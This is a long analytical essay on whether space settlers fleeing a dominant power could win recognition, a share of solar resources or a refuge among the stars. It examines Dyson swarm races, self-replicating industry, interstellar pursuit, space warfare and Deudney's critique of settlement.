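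Somaliland waited 34 years before a member of the United Nations, Israel, recognised it in December 2025. In mid-October 2026 Israel was still the only member to have done so, according to allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026). President Trump had just raised hopes in Somaliland by calling it "a totally different country" at a rally. The next month, Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026) reported that American policy had not changed.

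Somaliland also has a legal argument that settlers would lack, because it was briefly independent in 1960 before it joined Somalia. A report described in *Restoration, Not Secession* (Saxafi Media, 2026) argues that Somaliland is therefore restoring an old state rather than creating a new one. If 34 years of self-government and an earlier independence won it recognition from only one country, a new settlement on Mars could not expect quick recognition on its record alone and would need governments with their own reasons to help.

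### If one power controls the governments that could recognise it

While several strong states remain, recognition from even one could help the settlers a great deal, because that state could sell them parts, accept their ship registrations and bring legal claims for them. Von der Dunk thinks that rival sponsors of a mixed settlement might accept its independence as a compromise, because each would at least stop the others from controlling it. A dominant power would have no rivals to keep out, so it would not need to compromise.

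If the dominant power controlled every government on Earth, it alone would decide how many of them recognised a settlement. Under the declaratory theory, the settlement would still be a state, but nobody could enforce its rights. Settlements could recognise one another, as the breakaway territories of Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria do. Those three have gained little from it, because each depends on Russia for what it lacks. Settlements would gain much more if they could supply one another with chips and medicines, though the benefit would come from the trade.

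Recognition by the dominant power might be a sign that it had decided to leave the settlers alone, at least for now. Britain recognised the Transvaal republic but later annexed it.

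## Could one power take the solar system's resources first?

A dominant power could respect a settlement's borders and still take everything outside them. Its machines would mine the asteroids the settlers had hoped to use, and might eventually block the sunlight they depended on. Spacecraft have so far brought home only about 130 grams of asteroid material, so the case for this danger relies on models of how fast industry in space could grow.

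### Why a short head start can matter

A factory that copies itself grows exponentially, because each copy makes further copies. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes such a factory by its seed mass, which is the mass of the smallest factory that can make everything it needs to grow, and its doubling time, which is how long it takes to double its mass, power and output. According to the paper, a factory with a doubling time under a year should produce a large colony within two decades. Twenty doublings would multiply the seed's mass by about a million.

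Suppose two rivals start with equal factories that grow at the same rate, but one starts later. If *L* is the lag between them and *d* is the doubling time, then

leader's size / follower's size = 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

With a lag of one year, the leader is only about 1.15 times as large as the follower if the doubling time is five years, but 4,096 times as large if it is one month.

Because the follower is always a year behind the leader, the ratio between them stays the same while the doubling time is constant and rises if growth speeds up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AI could speed up the growth of whole economies in this way. Once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, its rivals would catch up, unless it had used its temporary lead to take the solar system's resources, which would make the lead permanent.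 The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

Nobody knows what the doubling time would be. In the lunar model by Metzger and colleagues, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), each set of equipment makes at most two new sets a year, which implies a doubling time of about eight months at best. Turyshev shows how sensitive such figures are to their assumptions. When he assumes slower printers, less sunlight and a 20% rejection rate for parts, the yearly output of one published design falls from 24.5 tonnes of parts to 2.24. If the output of Metzger's equipment fell by the same proportion, the equipment would take about seven years to double, and a one-year lead would give the leader only about 10% more equipment.

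### Three stages of competition

Jordan Stone, who researches space governance, thinks one actor could take control of humanity's long-term future at any of three stages. The first is a contest for Earth, which somebody might win with AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and then to the galaxy. Stone guesses the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%. He gives almost no weight to the third, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars.

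The prize in the second stage is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* puts the world's power use in 2019 at 18.35 trillion watts. So 0.1% of the Sun's output is about 21 billion times what people used, or about 4 billion times if the collectors turn a fifth of the light into electricity. Stone's figure is too low, at 700 million times as much energy as Earth for 0.1% of a full swarm.

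Stone expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. He calls this range subjective and has not published the model behind it, partly because he worries about showing people that swarms are easier to build than they thought. The *Review* gives a far slower estimate, in which a swarm based around Mars takes up to fifty years just to match the world's 2019 power use. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how hard such a technology would be to build, even with abundant AI labour.

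### The cost of catching up

Stone's main argument for a first-mover advantage is that catching up would soon become too expensive for a rival. In his example, the leader spends $500 million on the first collectors, which power the mining and manufacture of more. After four years the leader has about 80 times the original collector area, so a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to match it, about twice what NASA plans to spend on its lunar base. At the same growth rate, matching the leader after eight years would cost $3.2 trillion, and no rocket fleet could launch that much hardware quickly.

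Each of Stone's figures implies a doubling time:

| Figure | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| Collector area grows 80 times in four years | 7.6 months |
| Collector area grows 150 times in five years | 8.3 months |
| 99% of material mined in the last 4 of 31 years, in a 2013 plan to dismantle Mercury | 7.2 months |
| Five years to build each collector, in the same plan | 5 years, if build time equals doubling time |

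The last row does not fit the others. Stone told a reader that the five-year build time was "essentially the doubling time", but an industry that doubled every five years would mine only about 43% of its material in its last four years. With that doubling time, a rival who started four years late could catch up for about $870 million instead of $40 billion.

Stone also describes a graph in which the first mover ends up with about five times its rival's energy. At the Mercury plan's doubling time, that advantage requires a head start of about 17 months.

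### Could anyone build a swarm in secret?

A builder could get a long head start more easily if nobody noticed the construction. Stone suggests that the builder could pose as an asteroid-mining company and claim that its collectors only powered the mine. The builder could also hide the work behind the Sun, or turn its thin collectors edge-on to Earth. Stone gives concealment only about a 20% chance of working, and even then only for a short time.

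Turning solar collectors edge-on to Earth would do little to hide them in the asteroid belt. A working collector has to face the Sun, and from the belt the Sun and Earth are never more than about 30 degrees apart, so anyone on Earth would see most of the collector's sunlit face. The method could work for short periods closer to the Sun than Earth is, but a telescope elsewhere in the solar system would still find the collectors, just as it would find a factory behind the Sun.

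### Building in front of a rival

A builder closer to the Sun can shade everyone further out. Stone expects this to start a race inwards, ending where the collectors melt or cannot shed their heat at a reasonable cost. He thinks the builder with the best design might capture all of the Sun's energy, so several owners could not share it stably.

Inner orbits also require less material, because a sphere at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun has a hundredth of the area. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) estimates that a full swarm at Earth's distance would need a mass of at least about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms, since sunlight would blow away anything thinner. That is less than a tenth of the asteroid belt's mass. According to *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024), the belt could supply a sturdier shell, one millimetre thick, only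 within 0.09 of Earth's distance, where it would reach about 1,000 kelvin. Aluminium melts at 933 kelvin, and ordinary silicon solar cells stop working at much lower temperatures.

Shading rivals wouldn't give anyone the lead, though, because it would become a serious weapon only once the leader was close to winning anyway. If an evenly spread inner swarm catches a share *c* of the Sun's light, everyone outside it still gets 1 − *c* of their usual sunlight on average, so a swarm that caught 0.1% would reduce its rivals' sunlight by 0.1%. Shading would also affect Earth, where losing 1% of sunlight would cool the climate by a degree or two unless the builder left a gap.

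The risk of collisions would give rivals another reason to fight over orbits, or to agree on them. *Dust to Dust* (2026) calculates that a full, unsteered swarm on random orbits would destroy itself through collisions almost at once, so several owners would need a common traffic system. A weaker party might also threaten to wreck the swarm with debris, which would take far fewer resources than building a swarm.

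### What critics said about the race

One reader of Stone's essay agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive, but thought this was why no such gap would open. The reader argued that anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that every faction with the technology would start at once. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century. Stone replied that a weaker country could still get ahead if it already had mines and factories in space, invested far more than others would accept, or moved while they were struggling to survive.

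The reader's point depends on rivals having the same technology. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead in AI would last. Forethought's essay treats copying by rivals as the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Preventing copying would take a large, coordinated effort, but a small group that had seized power might be willing to make it.

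Another reader thought growth on Earth might settle the contest before space mattered. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American industrial data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year without further breakthroughs. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, he calculates that a solar grid designed for rapid copying could double in about 16 days if energy were the only limit, though robots and chips might slow its growth. Covering all of Earth's land with it would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, roughly 330 times the power people used in 2019.

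That is only about eight doublings. If industry doubled every month, a leader could fill Earth in eight months, before a rival a year behind had started. If it doubled every five years, a one-year lead would hardly matter on Earth or in space. The growth rates that make a small lead decisive in space would therefore usually make it decisive on Earth first. Space would matter separately if laws, neighbours or lack of land slowed growth on Earth, or if somebody already had industry in orbit. Stone accepted that the second stage might not add much, but pointed out that growth on Earth eventually runs into limits that a Dyson swarm would not face.

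The most sceptical reader compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith, and the industry Stone describes to a modern battery factory. The reader argued that closing the gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, "the opposite of discreet", and doubted that anyone could keep such an industry permanently, given radiation damage and the difficulty of sending power between planets. Stone's scenario, however, assumes that advanced AI comes first and automates the work, and it does not rely on secrecy. One or two mining companies openly build up infrastructure and asteroid claims, then start making collectors about five years before anyone else.

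The closest thing to a first step is a plan to put computers in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that SpaceX applied in early 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, but says that probably no more than a tenth of new data-centre capacity will go into space in the next few years. If each satellite collected 100 kilowatts, a million would collect 100 billion watts. Reaching a thousandth of the Sun's output would take another 42 doublings, which would take 42 years at one doubling a year or three and a half years at one a month.

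### Would dissenters need a share?

A settlement would need hardly any of this energy to survive. A million people using 100 kilowatts each, eight times the earlier estimate for growing one person's food, would use less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output. A power that held nearly all the rest could leave them alone and lose almost nothing. The settlers would not need a share of the growth as long as the power's machines left them their sunlight and mines.

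However, they could not make the power keep to that arrangement. A billionth of the Sun's output, spread over the 13-kilometre spot that the laser described earlier would make on Mars, would be about two million times as bright as sunlight on Earth. Building the emitters for such a weapon would be an enormous project for anyone but the owner of a Dyson swarm. To be safe without relying on the power's goodwill, or to become totipotent, a settlement would have to grow too.

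Its chances would depend on how far behind it started. Turned round, the lag formula gives

lag = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(leader's size / follower's size)

A settlement with a millionth of the power's industry is 20 doublings behind, or 20 years if both double yearly. It could close the gap only by growing faster or by starting first. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the forum version of Forethought's essay, suggests that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in the intelligence explosion. But such a nation would have to avoid attack and a severe embargo, and settlers fleeing a dominant power could expect both.

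The power would probably be most motivated to stop a settlement from becoming a rival during the race, while most of the solar system was still free. Once the power had taken nearly everything, the settlement would have little left to grow on and be much less of a threat. The power might then tolerate it, perhaps in return for inspections and a limit on its size. It might equally crush the settlement for setting a bad example, as the planters crushed Palmares. Machines told to use every asteroid could also destroy the settlement without anyone deciding to.

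Settlers could lower the risk by living where there is little to take. Sunlight at Neptune is about 900 times weaker than at Earth, so a dominant power seeking solar energy would have no reason to start there. The settlers would need nuclear energy, and the dominant power might still want their ice and metal later.

### Dividing resources in advance

An agreement could limit any one party's share before the race begins. Existing law does not, since the Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight one party may collect. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* partly credits the L5 Society, an American group of space settlement enthusiasts, with keeping the United States out of the Moon Agreement and its planned system for sharing resources. The society's members feared that the agreement would prevent space settlement, but its rules might have kept some of space open for later settlers.

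*Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) compares two designs for international rules. One would protect whoever arrives first, which would do little to restrain a fast-growing leader. The other would have an authority allocate access, as already happens for the deep seabed. Under the seabed rules, a company may have to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the authority then reserves one of the two sites for itself and developing countries. A similar rule could set aside half of each group of asteroids for communities that do not exist yet.

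Such rules may be easier to agree on early. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that governments care little about gains in the distant future, so they might sign generous terms to show goodwill, though it admits this may not hold in practice. The argument weakens as the gains come closer, and a government that believed Stone's dates would not see the Sun's energy as a distant gain. According to *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Francois and Polanco, 2026), the prospect of a treaty could also encourage an arms race, because a government can get better terms by first making its own companies more capable of conflict in space.

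*Space Resources, Common Property, and the Collective Action Problem* expresses doubt that states would share fairly, and cites Tonga, which obtained six valuable satellite positions through the international allocation system despite objections from the satellite operator Intelsat. But that system also gave a small country a share it could not have won in a race.

Any limit would have to apply early. A leader with a thousandth of the Sun's output is only ten doublings from a monopoly, even though its share still looks small. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. Other states would have to notice and act within that time, while they could still stop the leader. Dissenters would also need one of those states to represent them, because only governments would negotiate the shares.

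## Could settlers reach other stars before a dominant power's probes?

Settlers who could not hold a secure share of the solar system might try to leave it. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, and no spacecraft has reached another star. Any forecast of who would reach one first therefore rests on physics and guesses about what future engineers could build.

### How long could the power wait?

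Settlers who left first could still arrive last. Suppose that their destination is a distance *D* away, that they travel at speed *v*, and that the power's probes travel at a higher speed *u*. The power still arrives first if it delays its launch by less than

longest delay = *D* × (1/*v* − 1/*u*)

Settlers travelling 10 light-years at 1% of light speed would take 1,000 years, while probes at 50% of light speed would take 20. The dominant power could therefore launch its probes up to 980 years after the settlers left and still reach the star no later than they did.

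| Settlers' speed | Delay if probes reach 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 years | 988 years | 990 years |
| 10% | 80 years | 88 years | 90 years |
| 50% | none | 7.5 years | 10 years |

The delay grows with distance, so choosing a more distant star makes matters worse. The same formula gives the distance settlers can cover before probes travelling at 50% of light speed overtake them. With a century's head start, settlers travelling at 1% of light speed would cover about one light-year, which is not far enough to reach another star. At 10% of light speed, they would cover 12.5 light-years, a range that includes about thirty stars.

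Ordinary explorers face a similar problem, because ships that leave later will probably be faster. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap and calculated when a traveller to Barnard's Star should stop waiting for better engines. Dissenters have less reason to wait, because the dominant power's engines would improve too, and the power might stop them from leaving while they waited.

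### Why people would travel more slowly than machines

A crew needs air, food, living space and enough equipment to build a new home. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that a ship carrying couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. But they suggested that a machine able to build copies of itself might weigh 30 grams.

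At 1% of light speed, a 5,000-tonne ship has as much kinetic energy as humanity used in two weeks of 2019. At 50% of light speed, it has as much as humanity would use in 120 years at the 2019 rate. A one-kilogram probe at that speed has only as much as a large power station generates in about five months.

Braking widens the gap. A launcher at home can supply the initial push, but the ship must carry whatever it uses to stop. For the fission rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, whose exhaust leaves at about 4% of light speed,

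launch mass = arriving mass × *e*<sup>artanh(*v*) / 0.0397</sup>

where artanh(*v*), the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is almost equal to *v* at low speeds and larger at high ones.

| Arriving mass | Launch mass at 1% of light speed | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-gram machine | 39 grams | 380 grams | 31 tonnes |
| 5,000-tonne crewed ship | 6,400 tonnes | 63,000 tonnes | 5 billion tonnes |

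People also have to accelerate gently. A launch track that brought a crew to half of light speed at one Earth gravity would be about 9,500 times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Machines that could stand a hundred times the acceleration would need a track a hundredth as long. A laser pushing on a sail would remove the need for a track, but it would still take a lot of energy.

Settlers could match the probes' speed only by sending something lighter than living people. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, could store all the world's data and the brain connections of everyone in Britain. Nobody can yet record a human brain in that detail or run one on a computer. A founding group that cared more about preserving its values than about its members escaping might instead send an AI with its laws and history.

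### "Eternity in six hours"

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why people see no sign of aliens. If humans could reach millions of galaxies fairly easily, then so could aliens in those galaxies, which makes their absence harder to explain. To find out how easy it would be, the pair assumed that engineers will eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task, and then designed a project to send a probe to every reachable galaxy.

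The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The equipment turns a third of the sunlight into useful power and uses a tenth of that power to launch rock off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half the rock is made into solar collectors, which take five years to build and put in orbit. The first square kilometre can launch about 34 kilograms of rock a second, enough in five years for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. With growth that fast, the project takes Mercury apart completely in 31 years.

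The result is a Dyson swarm, made mostly of thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. The mirrors have a mass of about four kilograms per square metre and could be made of iron half a millimetre thick. The swarm powers launchers such as coilguns, which are rows of electromagnets that pull a probe along without touching it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the launchers' energy ends up in the probe.

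They based the 30-gram machine on living things. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet it builds a tree that makes more acorns. As an upper limit they took a 1980 design for a 500-tonne probe that would need 500 years to copy itself. Each 30-gram machine travels with a rocket to stop it, and they compared several kinds:

| Braking | Mass at launch | Speed | Galaxies in range | Probes sent to each | Time to launch them all |
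|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| Cosmic expansion alone | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The spare probes are meant to make up for those lost in collisions. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit as hard as a grenade, which is the strongest impact a probe is supposed to survive.

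The six hours in the title come from the fusion design. Each probe needs 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules and there are 1.52 billion of them. The collectors and launchers together put a sixth of the Sun's 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts into the probes, so

time = (1.52 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 9 × 10<sup>20</sup>) / (3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> / 6) ≈ 21,600 seconds

A power that only wanted to reach the settlers' likely destinations would need much less. About ten thousand stars lie within 100 light-years, and in about a seventh of a second the swarm could supply enough energy to send a fusion probe to every one of them.

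Suppose the power starts dismantling Mercury on the day the settlers leave for a star 10 light-years away, and launches no probes until the swarm is complete. Its probes travelling at 50% of light speed would arrive 51 years after the settlers leave. To get there first, the settlers would have to travel at nearly 20% of light speed.

### Which assumptions are weakest?

Armstrong and Sandberg say the most vulnerable parts of their design are its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency. They have no firm measurements of the larger dust grains between galaxies, and ten times as many as they assume would make it hard to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours.

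Sandberg told Luke Muehlhauser in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* that dust can be a few million times denser inside the galaxy than outside it, which would limit a small unshielded probe to perhaps 1,000 parsecs (3,300 light-years). He thought shielding could extend the range, based on an informal analysis he had not published.

Rocket efficiency has such a large effect because it sits in the exponent, so halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio of launch mass to payload. With 500-tonne machines as payload, the fusion launch takes 11,400 years instead of six hours, and Sandberg calculated that a 45% loss of efficiency would then stretch it to a billion years. Magnetic sails, which brake against the thin gas between stars, could avoid the need for braking fuel, but he cites an estimate that a sail would need about two centuries to stop a probe from 99% of light speed. The probe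 would cover more than a hundred light-years in that time, so it would have to fly more slowly to stop at a nearby star this way.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a much heavier probe in a June 2026 essay. For travel at 90% of light speed, he allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne of payload. He would send 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy because he expects most to fail. His launcher could be hundreds of times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Launching a trillion 50-tonne probes would take about three years of a full swarm's energy output, at the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Millidge would spread the work over a few thousand years.

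These doubts apply mainly to probes sent to other galaxies, so they give settlers bound for a nearby star little reason to expect to arrive first. Ten light-years is well within the dust limit. Even with 500-tonne machines and fusion brakes, a complete swarm could launch one toward each of the nearest ten thousand stars in about a month. The assumption that matters most to settlers is that the machines can copy themselves from raw rock without help from home. If they can't, the power's probes could still reach the star first but couldn't do much there.

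### Could a weaker group win the race?

Sandberg's later paper *Space races* (2018) considers rival groups setting out from the same place. It concludes that if each side can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everywhere, because it can send the same probes to the same places and use its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could put everything into a few very fast probes, but a rival that noticed could do the same. Dust and radiation limit how fast any probe can go, and once both sides reach that limit, extra wealth no longer makes probes faster.

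Sandberg thinks rivals would normally wait for their technology to mature before launching, because a small gain in speed makes up for a long delay. Waiting favors the richer side, so a weaker group may do best to surprise its rival by leaving early and in secret. A 30-gram machine and its launcher would be easier to hide than a crewed ship, though both would be hard to hide.

A poorer group can also overtake a richer one that plans carelessly. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years to go straight there. But if the rival first spends about ten years collecting energy from nearer stars, it can launch a faster probe and arrive after 214 years. Sandberg calls going straight to the target a major mistake by the richer group, which could have claimed the nearer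 stars itself.

*Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post, proposes another way for later probes to overtake earlier ones, which is to gather material and multiply in flight. A fleet of these probes could reach all parts of a galaxy at once, while an ordinary probe that had landed there thousands of years earlier was still spreading from star to star. Commenters objected that the fleet would have to accelerate everything it gathered to its own speed, which would take a huge amount of energy.

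### If two galaxies went to war

Whoever reaches a star first will own it only as long as they can keep it. Sandberg assumes that nobody will seize claimed resources, because an owner facing defeat could destroy them and leave the invader with a loss. This threat would deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not a power that wanted to prevent a rival from having them.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, November 2025) is the fullest argument that owners could keep the territory they hold. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has nothing left to invent. He assumes that the two are about equally strong and that known physics holds. He considers lasers, fast projectiles and invasion ships.

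A laser attack would arrive without warning. Millidge supposes that an attacker could put 10<sup>35</sup> watts on a target a few hundred kilometres across. At that power, blowing Earth apart would take about two thousandths of a second, not the ten millionths he gives. But the attacker would see each target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Over those five million years, a habitat drifting between the stars could end up about a thousand times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position by changing its speed by one metre per second. Stars and planets cannot change course to avoid a beam, so a careful civilisation would live in billions of moving habitats.

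Millidge says that launch apertures thousands of kilometres wide would be enough for such a laser, which is far too small. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, tests this with the formula given earlier for the width of a laser's spot. Rearranged, it gives

width of aperture ≈ 2.4 × wavelength × distance / width of spot

For infrared light of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres wide, the aperture must be about 190 million kilometres across, a little more than the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique's figure is hundreds of times too large. Millidge applies the same physics correctly to telescopes when he says that picking out a one-kilometre feature in Andromeda would take an array 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance.

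Planets would still be vulnerable after the correction. A 5,000-kilometre aperture would spread the beam over 11 million kilometres, but a 10<sup>35</sup>-watt beam that wide would still destroy Earth in about half an hour. A Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from its star would also be wide enough to produce the narrow beam, if its owner could precisely synchronise emitters on opposite sides of the star.

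Projectiles at 90% of light speed can steer towards a moving habitat as they approach. They also give warning, because the light from their launch arrives before they do:

warning = *D* × (1/*u* − 1)

The pursuit formula applies here, with light as the faster traveller. A defender would have almost 280,000 years of warning of a projectile launched from Andromeda, and would only have to blind it and push it slightly off course, not destroy it. According to the critique, a slight push is not enough, and deflecting a million-tonne projectile by 100 kilometres would take an estimated 10<sup>20</sup> joules. But launching that projectile takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

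Millidge considers invasion ships the weakest weapon. They have to carry fuel for braking, and the exhaust as they brake would point at the defenders and reveal their approach for thousands of years. On arrival, they would face an established industry while their own supplies were millions of years away. He expects an attacker to send them only after long bombardment, as small self-copying machines that hide in the wreckage.

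Millidge concludes that in a war between such civilisations, the attacker would lose more than it could gain. He makes exceptions for attackers driven by hatred or ideology, and for defenders who are young or unprepared. According to the critique, defence probably does win between galaxies, but Millidge's argument is circular because he assumes the sides are equal, when unequal sides are more likely.

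### A young settlement against an established power

Settlers who had just reached another star would have almost none of the advantages that Millidge attributes to defenders. They would live in one or a few places, with little industry and no network of sensors. He writes that attack and defence are much more finely balanced between neighbouring stars, even when both sides are equally strong, and that a young civilisation would take far fewer resources to destroy.

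At 10 light-years, an aperture of about 760 kilometres would produce a 300-kilometre spot. The attacker's information would be 20 years out of date when the beam arrived, rather than five million. A habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second could be anywhere within about 630,000 kilometres of its predicted position. A beam powered by a full Dyson swarm and widened to cover that whole area would still be more than 200,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. The settlers would have to vary their speed by nearly 500 metres per second to make the area so large that a beam covering it would be only as bright as sunlight on Earth.

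Settlers would get little warning of projectiles either. The light from a launch 10 light-years away would reach them ten years before a projectile travelling at 50% of light speed, but only 37 days before one travelling at 99%. A one-kilogram projectile at 50% of light speed would hit with the energy of about three million tonnes of TNT.

Although distance hurts settlers in the race, it would help them if they won. A power that waited to see them settle 10 light-years away would get the news ten years late, and its beam would take another ten years to arrive. That total of 20 years is less than the 31 that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for building a swarm. At 50 light-years, the settlers would have a century, which might be enough to build their own swarm and threaten to retaliate. But the power could guess their destination when they left and time its attack for their arrival.

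If the dominant power's machines reached a star first, the settlers would arrive at a place that had already been an industrial centre for decades or centuries. The machines could refuse them fuel for the journey home or onwards without needing weapons.

### Could the first division of the stars be permanent?

In a Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill argues that defence-dominance could fix the ownership of star systems indefinitely. War has regularly redrawn borders on Earth, but if nobody could take a star system by force, whoever held it at the start could keep it for as long as they liked. Owners might still trade systems or give them away, though the outcome would depend heavily on the first division.

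The rule for that division would then matter a great deal. If stars went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were strongest when interstellar travel became possible would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A committee could share out the stars on some principle, but if the principle was bad, later generations would be stuck with it. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, retelling Millidge's argument in 2026, draws a similar conclusion about galaxies, where a land grab lasting a few million years might settle who owns what.

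MacAskill's argument holds only if defenders have a strong advantage between star systems, but Millidge finds a large advantage only between galaxies. A dominant power might therefore be able to take a neighbouring star from its first owner. The first owner's hold would be more secure if the two were more evenly matched or farther apart.

Permanent control of stars would benefit dissenters who got one of their own, since no later ruler could take it from them. It would be a disaster for dissenters if the dominant power's probes had already claimed every star, because no later group could win one. It would also protect a tyrant who took over a refuge, since outsiders could not force their way in to help.

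### Flight beyond reach

Because the universe's expansion is speeding up, some places are permanently out of range. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the cosmic event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, have already crossed it, though we still see light they emitted long ago.

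The limit is closer for anything slower than light. The distances below are present-day distances, derived from Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for probes and Sandberg's figures for light.

| Launch speed | Farthest reachable distance |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light-years |
| 80% | 7.6 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion |
| Light | 15.4 billion |

*Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates that a ship must travel faster than 1% of light speed to ever get beyond the Virgo cluster, a relatively near group of galaxies.

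Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that fugitives might leave for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that, by the time the dominant group worked out their direction, nobody could catch them. For every year that a pursuer delays, the limit of what light can reach moves inwards by one light-year, and the limit for probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light moves almost as fast. If both sides flew at 99%, a century's head start would therefore put fewer than a hundred of the roughly four billion galaxies the fugitives could reach beyond the pursuers' range. Those galaxies lie at the fugitives' own limit, where the expansion of the universe would have slowed a coasting probe almost to a halt, and getting there would take more than ten times the universe's present age.

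Settlers could choose a nearer galaxy and wait for the expansion of the universe to cut it off, but light leaving Earth at any time in roughly the next 20 billion years could still reach a galaxy now 4 billion light-years away. Waiting would never help within the Milky Way. Gravity holds it and its close neighbours, including Andromeda, together against the expansion, so no star that a crewed ship could plausibly reach will ever pass beyond pursuit.

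Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the best way to stop people from escaping is to get everywhere first, with "police probes" that sit unobtrusively in each galaxy and act only if somebody arrives. A dominant power could do this even if it had no use for the galaxies. They also mention a mass exodus in every direction, with settlers hoping that the power could not catch every ship. That would work best before the power had a Dyson swarm. Afterwards, it could use the fusion design to send a probe towards each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars with about six weeks of the swarm's output, if the probes could survive the dust.

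A small group might do better to avoid stars altogether. Millidge recommends moving some people into free-floating habitats far from any planet, as protection against hostile aliens, and the same reasoning applies to a hostile power on Earth. A habitat's heat would look about four billion times fainter from one light-year away than from the Earth–Sun distance. The thousand people in the earlier example needed 12 megawatts to grow their food. Fusion plants that turned a third of their fuel's energy into electricity could supply that for a thousand years with less than four tonnes of fuel. Nobody has built such a plant, and the settlers would have no nearby asteroid to mine for spare parts. But the dominant power would have to search the space between stars to find them, and police probes waiting beside stars might never detect them passing.

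## Does spreading into space make catastrophe more likely?

A group hiding between the stars might be free of a dominant power, but nobody else could check what it was building. Several writers think that spreading into space would put humanity in more danger. They rely on political theory, probability and some unconfirmed physics.

### Deudney's argument in *Dark Skies*

Daniel Deudney does not object to everything people do in space. He wants more space science, and satellites that monitor the environment and arms-control treaties. He objects to settling other worlds, mining asteroids and building large structures in space. The argument of his 2020 book runs roughly as follows:

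1. Distant settlements will grow apart in politics and culture, and eventually in biology.
2. No common government will hold them together.
3. The technology for moving asteroids and building habitats will let many of them devastate a planet.
4. Armed communities with no government above them tend to fight, as states on Earth have.
5. Fear of the settlements could push Earth towards a tyrannical world government, even without a war.
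6. People should therefore not settle space until they can govern themselves much better.

The fifth step is Deudney's point that a world government with armed rivals in space would have a reason to restrict its citizens. Once people had settled elsewhere, it would become "one of many world governments", a phrase Crawford's 2022 review quotes from Deudney's *Dark Skies*. Alexander Hamilton warned Americans in the 1780s that people in constant danger become "willing to run the risk of being less free". According to Crawford, Deudney wants to postpone settlement for "at least the next several centuries", not forever.

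The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* objects that Deudney never compares this future with one in which everybody stays on Earth. A nuclear war, a supervolcano or a large asteroid could kill everyone on Earth, but people living in space could survive and resettle it. That is a real advantage, but only self-sufficient settlements would provide it, and even optimists such as Skran expect an independent civilisation in space to take hundreds of years.

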